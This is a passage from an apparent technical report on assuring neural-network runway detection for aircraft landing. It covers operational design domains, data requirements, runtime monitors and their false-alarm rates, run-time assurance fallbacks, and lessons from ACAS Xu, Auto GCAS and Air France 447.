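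| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | Altitude and distance |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 4° on either side | Satellite position |
| Attitude | Bank and heading within 10°; nose between level and 8° down | Inertial sensors |
| Runway | Distinctive markings; whole runway visible | Airport database, which does not show snow or obstructions |
| Light and weather | Clear daylight; no fog or rain | Clock and weather reports |
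| Camera (illustrative) | Clean lens; brightness, contrast and blur within set limits | Measurements on the image |

The distance limit reflects how small a runway looks from far away. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. At that distance, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

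Some limits apply only in combination. Low sun is harmless behind the aircraft but can blind a camera that faces it, so a designer might exclude sun below 10° only when it is also within 30° of the camera's line of sight. The ODD from Dario and colleagues also has a combined condition, which requires the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of only one runway. Suppose an aircraft is lined up with a runway that has a parallel neighbour 300 metres away. The neighbour is within 4° of the aircraft's path until the aircraft is about 4.3 kilometres out, so the approach begins outside the ODD even though each individual value in the table is within range.

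Parallel runways are common enough to make this condition a serious restriction. Valentin and colleagues used LARDv2, a public collection of approach images, and about 64% of it comes from airports with parallel runways. The researchers dealt with the ambiguity by adding a small coloured block to the corner of each of these images to indicate whether the network should find the left, right or centre runway.

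An ODD can also omit a condition nobody thought of. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* argues that no single list of conditions could serve every use in aviation, and proposes a structured way for developers to build their own. EASA asks experts in both the aircraft system and the learned component to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other.

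### Matching the data to the ODD

In learning assurance, EASA's process for developing a learned component, developers use the ODD to decide what data they need. They define the ODD's parameters (objective DA-03) and set quality requirements for the data, such as accuracy, traceability and completeness (DA-04). They then collect images that fit the ODD (DM-01) and divide them into three separate sets (DM-06). They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set to evaluate the version they chose.

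Two frames taken a second apart are almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network may do well on the test only because it has memorised the scene. Dario and colleagues therefore kept all images of a given runway in the same set. They also checked the 12,212 training images in LARD, the predecessor of LARDv2, against their ODD and removed those outside the approach cone, which left about 64% for training.

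Under Objective DM-07, developers should verify that the data are complete and representative. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the images in each. One box might hold images taken 2 to 3 kilometres out, slightly left of the centreline, in the early morning. The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters with five bands each give 15,625 boxes, more than the number of images in the LARD training set, and ten give almost ten million. Some boxes will always be empty, and somebody has to judge which of them matter.

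The EU research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) studied methods for making that judgement. According to EASA, it found that developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually extensive expert work. One method reduces many image properties to two or three dimensions, so that developers can plot the images and look for clusters and gaps. Another uses entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, to find regions so complex that the data set probably has too few examples of them. A third compares samples between sets, such as the training and test sets. Experts are still needed with all of these methods, because a plot of the collected images may show no gap for a condition that nobody photographed.

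A dataset is representative if conditions appear in it in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests can compare its distribution of altitude, time of day or brightness with what developers expect in service. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

Developers then have to estimate how the network will perform on images it has never processed. Objective LM-04 asks for a limit on the gap between its error in development and its error in service. One classical limit is

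gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training images, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. For a model type with d equal to one million, keeping the gap below one percentage point would take about 120 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful for neural networks.

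A large test set gives a more practical limit, which does not depend on the model's complexity. If a network makes no errors on N independent test images, its error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To claim fewer than one error per million images, developers would need about three million independent images without an error, and successive frames from one approach are not independent. The claim would also hold only for flights that resemble the test set, so in objective DA-02 EASA asks developers to include ODD monitoring, performance monitoring and detection of unfamiliar inputs in the component's requirements.

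### Range checks

The simplest runtime monitor compares measurements from other sensors, such as position, altitude and bank angle, with the limits in the ODD and reports whether the aircraft is within them. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can verify it in much the same way as conventional avionics software.

A range check misses any condition the aircraft cannot measure, such as snow on the runway markings, and any error the network makes inside the limits. In their experiment, Dario and colleagues could check only position and attitude because their synthetic images came with no weather information.

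### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A second kind of monitor checks whether the image itself differs from the training images. Dario and colleagues measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of visible edges in every training image. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property and marked its extremes. In operation, the monitor flags an image if any of its four values falls in those extremes.

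This detector can flag an unusually dark or blurred image. It has no information about what the image shows, so it would accept an image of a taxiway in ordinary daylight. More elaborate detectors learn to recognise unfamiliar content, but they are learned components too, so developers have to provide evidence for them.

Other monitors use the values that the network computes internally before its output. Dario and colleagues recorded the range of these values for correct detections and flagged any image that produced values outside it. Valentin and colleagues used a network that divides an image into small patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. They broke these representations down into 512 recurring patterns. They labelled a pattern "content" if it appeared about equally often in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps, and "style" if it was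 concentrated in some of the sources.

The monitor checks which patterns are present. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, it separated images that contained a runway from images cropped to exclude it. Given one image of each kind, it would tell which was which about 96% of the time. However, a missing runway is a much cruder failure than a runway corner misplaced by a few pixels, which is the error that would send an aircraft off its path.

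Valentin and colleagues also proposed checking that a network relies mainly on content patterns, but this check did not distinguish their main network from a less accurate version. The main network placed 82% of its weight on content patterns and had a median error of 1.9 pixels. The other version, whose training did not start from a general-purpose image model, placed 80% on them and had a median error of 3.2 pixels.

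### Confidence scores and calibration

Most object-detection networks give each detection a score between 0 and 1. A monitor can reject detections that score below a threshold. The score is only useful as a probability if the network is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) that such scores often overestimate or underestimate the real uncertainty.

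Developers can test calibration by grouping detections with similar scores and counting how many in each group are correct. If 1,000 detections have scores near 0.95 and only 870 are correct, the network is overconfident. Developers can then rescale the scores using images they kept out of training.

Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration in particular conditions. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.95 to 900 images in clear light and 100 images with glare. It is right on 891 of the clear images and 59 of the glare images, or 950 of the 1,000, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But a pilot landing into low sun would be using guidance that is wrong on about four images in ten, while the score stayed at 0.95.

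### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

A monitor can produce a range of answers that should contain the true one, instead of scoring a single answer. Conformal prediction does this for runway detection by enlarging the box that the network draws around the runway. The next stage of the system crops the image to that box and looks for the runway's corners. If the box cuts off some of the corners, the calculated position becomes unreliable.

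The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate, α, and runs the network on n calibration images not used in training. For each side of the predicted box around the runway, the developer measures how far that side would have to move outwards to enclose the runway, and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. Each of the four sides gets a quarter of the allowed misses, so the margin for a side is the distance at position (n + 1) × (1 − α/4), with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.3, this is the 925th smallest distance. The system then adds these margins to every new box.

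Zouzou and colleagues tested this method on the LARD images with two widely used detectors. Both scored very well on the usual measure of overlap, but their original boxes almost never enclosed the whole runway. The target was 70% coverage, and the enlarged boxes achieved 73.9% to 77.1%, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) reports a similar improvement for trains. With a target of 90%, enlarging the boxes raised the share that enclosed the whole signal from about 11% to between 89% and 92%.

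A system that misses part of the runway in up to three out of ten images falls far short of what a landing would need. Developers can set a lower miss rate, but the method then needs more data and usually produces larger boxes. For a miss rate of one in a million, the formula needs at least about four million calibration images to give a finite margin.

The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A flight in fog breaks this condition if all the calibration images show clear weather. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average. The detector could draw a bad box in every frame of one approach while the average over all approaches still met the target. According to the railway study, the guarantee covers only objects the detector has found, so it gives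 no protection if the network misses the runway.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same mathematics to set the threshold for alerts during test flights, so that the rate of missed dangers stays below a figure the user selects. This does not by itself limit the number of false alarms.

### Comparison with an independent sensor

Another monitor compares the camera's estimate of a quantity, such as the aircraft's sideways position, with an estimate from another source, such as satellite navigation. It raises a flag if the two differ by more than a set limit.

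The limit depends on the usual errors of both sensors. If the sideways errors are independent, with standard deviations of 3 metres for the camera and 4 metres for the satellite receiver, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, a limit of 15 metres would produce a false alarm in about 0.3% of comparisons. Confusing the runway with a taxiway 150 metres away would produce a difference of about 150 metres, well over the limit.

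Dario and colleagues observe that such redundancy is difficult for computer vision because there is no simple alternative to a neural network for interpreting an image. But a landing system turns the image into a position, which other sensors can check. The camera is needed only if satellite navigation isn't accurate and trustworthy enough to land with, but even a less accurate satellite position can expose a large camera error.

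This comparison misses errors smaller than the limit and errors that both sources share. If the camera software and the satellite check use the same wrong runway coordinates from a database, they may agree on the wrong place. With only two sources, the monitor also cannot determine which one has failed. Still, it is the only monitor described here that would reliably catch the camera software mistaking a taxiway for the runway with high confidence in good light.

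### How well three monitors worked together

Dario and colleagues tested a range check, a detector of unfamiliar images and a monitor of internal values on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in the training data. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

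| Monitor | Wrong detections rejected | Wrong detections accepted | Correct detections rejected | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Range check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The first three columns of results are percentages of all images. The last column follows from them.

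Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught almost half of the errors. The results in the last column are less favourable. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so 20.2% of random rejections would be justified. The range check and the detector of unfamiliar images did hardly better. With all three monitors in use, the system rejected about 41% of the images, yet the error rate among those it accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

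The monitors in this experiment were deliberately simple, and the researchers judged each image separately, whereas a real system could combine many frames. Some test images came from outside the ODD, so the test set did not represent normal flights. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind reject too many correct detections for safety-critical use.

### Why most alerts can be false

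Real approaches outside the ODD should be far rarer than errors were in that test, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose that 1 approach in 10,000 is outside the ODD, and that a monitor raises an alert on 99% of those approaches and on 1% of all others. In a million approaches, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 outside the ODD and raise 9,999 false alerts on the other 999,900. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alerts would be true.

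A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would get about two false alerts a year and might never get a true one in a whole career. This happens even though the monitor is 99% accurate on both kinds of approach. The same monitor is much more informative where unsuitable conditions are common:

| Approaches outside the ODD | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
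| 1 in 10 | 92% |

A designer could therefore make the monitor more sensitive when a weather report suggests trouble, and less sensitive on a clear day.

The calculation treats each approach as one decision, but an approach from 3 nautical miles takes almost 80 seconds, and at ten images a second the monitor would make nearly 800 decisions. If each image independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, almost every approach would produce at least one. The monitor could instead wait until most of the last ten images look wrong. That would remove isolated false alarms and delay real ones by about a second, but it would not remove false alarms caused by persistent glare.

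Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it usually misses more real problems. For half of the alerts to be true when 1 approach in 10,000 is outside the ODD, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Two monitors could achieve this, and still catch 98% of the real cases, if the system alerted only when both raised a flag and their errors were independent. Independence is hard to achieve because the same patch of fog can trigger both monitors. Dario and colleagues used the opposite rule, rejecting an image if any monitor flagged it, which caught more errors but also rejected more correct detections.

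The right alert threshold depends on the response an alert triggers. With about 100 false alerts for every true one, a response is worthwhile only if its benefit in a real case is more than about 100 times the harm it does in a false one. Discarding an image and waiting a tenth of a second for the next does almost no harm, but a go-around uses fuel, takes time and adds to the pilot's workload.

The system should not send every flag to the pilot. Software can discard single images, compare the camera with another sensor and keep a record for engineers. The pilot needs an alert if the problem persists, or if the guidance is about to become unavailable and a fallback has to take over. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a developing fault, so the designer also has to limit how long software may compensate without informing the pilot.

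Many ODD checks can take place before the approach begins. The crew can learn of snow on the runway from a weather report or an airport notice while there is still time to choose another kind of guidance. Such a check has few false alarms if the report is accurate, and nobody has to decide what to do a few seconds before touchdown.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A monitor that detects unfamiliar images may be checking for the wrong thing, because a network can be right about an image unlike any in its training set and wrong about one that looks ordinary. Dario and colleagues cite Guérin and colleagues, who found that unfamiliarity is at best a rough indicator of error.

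Their own second experiment supports this. They added artificial fog, blur, noise and excessive brightness to the test images at three levels of severity. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on about 71% of the images, but the detector of unfamiliar images rejected 94% of those correct results. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the detector caught only about one in six of those errors.

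One reply is that safety requires evidence as well as correct answers. If developers never tested the network in fog, they cannot know that it is right on 71% of foggy images, and the authority has not approved it for fog. It is then reasonable to reject those images, even if many of the results are correct. Dario and colleagues add that disturbances like fog are rare, so frequent rejections during them may be acceptable.

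This reply works well for fog, which the ODD explicitly excludes. It is weaker for a statistical boundary such as "brighter than almost all training images". That boundary may only reflect which airports the developers photographed, so crossing it does not show that the aircraft has left the ODD. If images are repeatedly rejected for this reason, it is better to collect more of them and retrain the network.

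Researchers can also try to detect errors directly from the network's internal values. On ordinary images, a larger share of this monitor's rejections were justified than with either of the other monitors. It failed under heavy noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images and the monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors. The noise had probably disturbed the internal values that the monitor relied on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and applying the internal monitor to the rest.

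The objection is convincing when a system presents unfamiliar conditions to the pilot as evidence of an error. "The camera guidance has not been tested in these conditions" would be a more accurate message than "the camera guidance is wrong", and it calls for a different response. Developers should also judge every monitor by how much wrong guidance it prevents, since a detector can recognise unusual images very well and still do little for safety.

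### What operators need to know about the limits

Objectives EXP-18 and EXP-19 in EASA's guidance concern the training and information operators need to deal with these limits. Pilots need the limits in terms that apply to a flight, such as "do not use with snow on the runway markings" or "not approved for these parallel runways". An ODD written for engineers will not serve this purpose, because a pilot cannot judge image entropy or a lateral angle of 4°.

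Training also has to cover how monitors fail. Pilots could practise one approach with a true alert, one with a false alert, and one in which the guidance wrongly follows a taxiway and no alert appears. The last is the most important, because pilots who have practised only with alerts may assume that no alert means the guidance is right.

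## Falling back safely when a learned component fails

When a monitor rejects the runway network's guidance, something else has to take over within seconds to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers usually arrange this through run-time assurance, an architecture in which a monitor hands control from a complex function to a trusted fallback before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. They then have to prove that the simpler monitor and fallback will act in time when the learned component is wrong, instead of proving that the learned component is always right.

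### The parts of a run-time assurance system

Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, credits to Sha (2001). This architecture runs a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify fully alongside a simple one that has been thoroughly verified. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the vehicle nears the edge of the region where that controller can still keep it safe. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a highly optimised main controller and a secondary controller that uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

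The fallback does not have to do the same job as the function it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A go-around is therefore a good fallback for a landing system, even though it does not land the aircraft.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out the architecture for aviation. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it for unmanned aircraft but expects that it may also suit crewed ones. Its architecture has five parts:

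| Part | What it does | In the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task, without conventional aviation assurance | Camera and neural network |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | Rejects impossible or inconsistent sensor readings |
| Safety monitor | Decides whether the complex function may stay in control | Compares the camera's position with the satellite position |
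| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects the autopilot to the camera guidance or the fallback |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Keeps the aircraft within safe limits | A go-around that uses no camera data |

ASTM allows a person to act as either the complex function or the fallback. In the runway system, the pilot decides when to go around and is therefore part of the fallback, so the pilot's reaction time counts towards the time the fallback needs.

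The more harm a failure of the complex function could cause, the more rigorously engineers must develop the other parts. For camera guidance in fog, the monitor, switch and fallback would need the highest assurance level, and a manufacturer could then argue that the network can stay at level C. ASTM warns designers not to use the architecture to make up for a badly designed complex function. EASA sets a similar limit in objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02, under which a monitor with a traditional backup may compensate for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not in the safety assessment.

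Designers also have to work out where the architecture gives protection. ASTM defines its coverage as

coverage = (conditions in which at least one fallback works) ∩ (conditions in which at least one monitor works),

where ∩ means that both must hold. Suppose that a satellite comparison can detect a camera error in any weather, but the only fallback is for the pilot to land by eye. In fog, the system would detect the error and have nothing safe to switch to, so fog lies outside the coverage, and ASTM forbids using the system there. Adding more monitors would not help, but adding the go-around as a fallback would.

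### When to switch

A vehicle can be within its safety limits but already unable to stay within them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while there is still enough room for it to work.

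Suppose a vehicle is moving towards a limit at speed v, and the fallback takes effect after a delay of t seconds. In that time, the vehicle covers a distance of v × t. The fallback then slows the movement at a constant rate a. Stopping it takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds a distance of v²/(2a). The monitor has to switch no later than when

distance to the limit = v × t + v²/(2a).

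If an aircraft is drifting sideways on a taxiway at 1 metre per second and the fallback takes effect after 1 second, the aircraft moves 1 metre during the delay. A fallback that can slow the drift at 0.5 metres per second squared then stops it in another 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 metre, so the monitor needs a margin of 2 metres. At twice the drift speed, the margin rises to 6 metres, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

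This calculation assumes that the drift stays constant during the delay, but a faulty network is still steering then and may increase it. If the network accelerates the aircraft towards the edge at 0.5 metres per second squared for the whole second, the drift reaches 1.5 metres per second. The aircraft covers 1.25 metres during the delay and 2.25 metres during the correction, or 3.5 metres in total.

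If the wheels have 3 metres of pavement on each side when the aircraft is on the centreline, a 2-metre margin means the system has to switch to the fallback when the aircraft is 1 metre off centre. A 3.5-metre margin does not fit, so the designer has to shorten the delay, limit how sharply the network can steer, or slow the aircraft. Halving the taxi speed halves the sideways drift from the same heading error, to 0.5 metres during a one-second delay.

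The margin also has to cover errors in the measurements and in the assumed correction. If the monitor's position could be wrong by half a metre, the designer adds half a metre. If a wet surface halves the correction the aircraft can achieve, the second part of the margin doubles. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to start the fallback.

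The same calculation gives a minimum height for a go-around. If the pilot and engines take 3 seconds to respond at the normal descent rate of 3.7 metres per second, and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at 1 metre per second squared, it loses about 11 metres of height during the delay and another 7 before it stops descending. If the camera has guided the aircraft towards a taxiway where an airliner with a 12-metre tail is waiting, the go-around has to begin at least 30 metres above the ground, plus a margin for error, so even an accurate monitor would be too late if it detected the mistake at 25 metres.

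Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance and store it on board, or the monitor can continually simulate what would happen if the fallback took over now. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a stored region needs little computing power in operation, but it is hard to calculate for complicated vehicles and may be much smaller than the true safe region. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead it looks.

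The Simplex architecture normally requires engineers to prove the fallback safe before use. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, these checks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands. With this approach, safety depends on the checking software and on how accurately its model represents the real aircraft.

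### Estimating how often the whole system fails

Run-time assurance can fail because the monitor misses a dangerous output or because the fallback fails after the switch. If these events are independent and rare, the chance of failure on one approach is roughly

(chance of a dangerous output × chance that the monitor misses it) + (chance of switching × chance that the fallback fails).

The chance of switching includes false alarms. Suppose the network produces a dangerous output on 1 approach in 1,000 and the fallback fails once in 100,000 uses. The table shows the effect of making the monitor more sensitive, using illustrative figures throughout.

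| Monitor setting | Dangerous outputs missed | Approaches with a switch | Failures from missed outputs, per million approaches | Failures of the fallback, per million approaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 1 in 3,000 | 3 in 100 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| High sensitivity | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The most sensitive monitor is no safer than the least sensitive one, because it triggers the fallback so often that the fallback's own failures account for most failures. With one approach every two flight hours, even the medium setting gives about three failures in ten million flight hours. This rate is within the limit for major failures but exceeds the limits for hazardous and catastrophic ones.

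Both products in the formula assume independence, but low sun can violate that assumption. If, at the low-sensitivity setting, glare causes 1% of the network's dangerous outputs and also blinds a monitor that uses the same camera, the monitor misses all of those outputs and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then about 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and the total rises from 1.1 to about 11 failures per million approaches. Testing the monitor in ordinary light would not reveal this increase.

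The condition that triggers a switch to the fallback can also make the fallback fail. Suppose the system switches on 1 approach in 100, one switch in ten happens in fog, and the fallback is a landing by eye. The fallback then fails on at least one switch in ten, or at least one approach in a thousand. A go-around avoids this problem because it does not require a view of the runway. The comparison with satellite position does not require one either, so it is more useful than a second image check, even if the image check is better on average.

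Two copies of the runway network would offer little protection, since both would misread the same image. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry's main concern about redundant copies failing together is software faults common to all of them, and that engineers usually defend against these faults by using different designs. Two networks with different designs may still share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same images. EASA notes that the safety assessment may lead to requirements that the protective functions be independent of the learned component.

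Hobbs and colleagues point out that with run-time assurance, engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the complex function, and ASTM expects this to make upgrades after certification easier. But engineers still have to measure how each new version changes the switching rate. According to the formula, a retrained network that triggers twice as many switches doubles the number of fallback failures, even if the monitor and fallback are unchanged.

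### Three systems and their fallbacks

A vehicle on the ground can often fall back by stopping. Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace describes such a design in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). The learned component is a neural network that estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images so that the aircraft can steer along it.

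Three conventional monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. One integrates satellite velocity measurements, another detects the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third integrates acceleration when the other two are unavailable. The system uses the monitor with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked. It then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This avoids unnecessary stops on a runway that other aircraft need.

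To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained some networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and tested it by having it taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

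Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, partly because the monitor only has to confirm that the wheels will stay on the pavement, which requires less precision than following the centreline. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, and he lists the decision to land or go around among the further problems for this architecture.

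ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, can use a different kind of fallback because engineers already have an approved answer for every situation it covers. Every second, it looks up the encounter between two aircraft in precomputed tables and selects one of five advisories: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, which is hard to fit in aircraft computers. Neural networks can approximate them in much less memory, but sometimes give a different advisory.

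These errors are concentrated in the encounters that matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks agreed with the tables in only about 57% to 70% of situations that called for a turn. A high average score can hide this because aircraft that are far apart rarely need to turn.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues combined neural networks with conventional lookup tables. They divided the possible encounters into small boxes and used verification software to find every box in which a network might give an advisory that the tables would not. They stored the original table entries for those boxes in a "safety net". In flight, a simple check determines which box the encounter is in, and the system uses the stored entry if there is one and the network otherwise. The check does not have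 to detect network errors, because the engineers identified the doubtful cases beforehand.

They tested a reduced version with fixed speeds and horizontal turns only, which left 304,000 boxes. The slower verification tools still ran for 48 to 63 hours. Damour and colleagues calculated that the stored boxes took up about 4 kilobytes for each of their two preferred designs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 162 and 39 kilobytes for the same work. By either estimate, the safety net is tiny compared with the original tables.

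Christensen and colleagues then checked every point on a grid for simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the data and a table corrected the rest. Together, the network and table were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original data for horizontal avoidance and more than 10 times smaller for vertical avoidance. However, these designs guarantee agreement only at the grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues checked whole regions. The full systems' tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than those tested.

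This method is attractive for functions that engineers can specify completely, but no table gives the correct runway position for every possible camera image. Engineers therefore cannot find all the runway network's errors before flight. The runway system needs a monitor that can detect previously unseen errors, and such monitors are much less reliable.

When a US Air Force F-16 is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. Auto GCAS contains no learned component and supervises the pilot. An ASTM appendix about such systems treats the pilot as the "unassured function" because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

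Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The student did not respond to automatic warnings or to his instructor's radio calls, so an alert alone could not have saved him. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

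The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that repeatedly took the controls during normal flying would be dangerous. Pilots would also be tempted to turn it off. The designers therefore made Auto GCAS intervene late and accepted that it would not prevent every crash.

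A similar ranking would help the designers of the runway system. A go-around can do harm if it sends the aircraft towards other traffic, and it interrupts a pilot who can see the runway and is landing normally. In fog, however, the designers may need to rank preventing a collision above avoiding interruption, because the pilot has much less information to correct a mistake with.

### A ladder of degraded modes

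Taking away all the guidance at the first sign of trouble would often be unnecessary. Graceful degradation means losing capability in planned, recognisable steps, each of which leaves the vehicle safe and the operator able to cope. The runway system could have five modes:

| Mode | When to use it | Who steers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full guidance | The camera and other sensors agree | Autopilot | Camera guidance with normal limits |
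| Reduced authority | The monitor has rejected several images, but the position still agrees with other sensors | Autopilot | Camera guidance with tighter limits on bank and descent |
| Advice only | Doubt persists, but the pilot can see the runway | Pilot | The camera display as an aid |
| Conventional instruments | The camera has failed or contradicts another sensor | Pilot, or the autopilot if it can follow radio signals | Radio signals, satellite position, altitude and distance |
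| Go-around | No guidance is trustworthy, or there is no time to change mode | Pilot or autopilot | Attitude, altitude and engine thrust |

Reduced authority limits the damage an error can do before anyone corrects it. If a wrong position estimate makes the autopilot hold a bank of 5° for three seconds, the aircraft moves almost 4 metres sideways. With a limit of 2°, it moves about 1.5 metres. But the same limit weakens correct responses, so a gusty crosswind might push the aircraft off its path. The designer has to test this mode in the strongest wind in which the system is allowed to use it.

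Moving from reduced authority to advice only is a minor change in the software, but it adds a lot to the pilot's workload because the pilot now has to fly the aircraft as well as judge whether the display is right. If radio guidance is available, it may be better to skip this step and let the autopilot follow the radio signals. The advice-only mode is also unsuitable in fog, because the pilot cannot check the display against the runway.

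Height limits how many fallback modes the aircraft can step through. If a pilot needs ten seconds to notice and adjust to each change, four changes take 40 seconds, during which the aircraft descends about 150 metres. Below that height, the system should not work through the modes one at a time. ASTM allows for this by requiring a priority scheme when several fallbacks are available, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome.

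In section C.4.5 of Issue 02, EASA adds four objectives for handling failures. The system should be able to diagnose the failure and give the operator the relevant information (HF-31), propose a solution (HF-32), and help the operator carry it out (HF-33). It should also inform the operator that it keeps logs of failures for later analysis (HF-34). For HF-33, EASA describes a system that proposes an action and carries it out once the operator confirms.

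Five kilometres from the runway, it could work well for the system to report that the camera and satellite positions disagree, propose switching to radio guidance, and switch when the pilot agrees. At 60 metres above the ground, the pilot has no time to consider a diagnosis and a proposal, so the crew should decide before the approach that any such failure means a go-around. The system can explain the cause once the aircraft is climbing.

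The diagnosis also has to come from a component that has evidence of what happened. The runway network cannot report that it has mistaken a taxiway for a runway, because it has no separate evidence to check its output against. The monitor can detect that two positions conflict but not which one is wrong, so it should report the disagreement and propose a fallback that uses neither source.

### Air France 447 and an abrupt loss of automation

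The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when automation suddenly hands a difficult situation to the crew, although no learned component was involved. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The flight computers detected that the readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their normal protection against a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

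One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The crew did not recover from the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The original fault, invalid airspeed readings, had lasted only about a minute.

The automatic checks had detected the bad data, but the fallback failed. Within seconds, the pilots had to take manual control at high altitude, interpret conflicting information and recognise that they had lost stall protection. An automatic fallback could have held a safe pitch and engine thrust, neither of which depends on airspeed measurements, and this might have given the pilots time to work out what had happened. A designer would need to check that such a fallback did not cause trouble in turbulence or during other failures.

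The accident also illustrates ASTM's coverage rule. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right correction, but when a pilot did so, the speed rose and the warning could return. The monitor had stopped working in the condition where the crew most needed it, and the crew could take its silence to mean that the problem was over.

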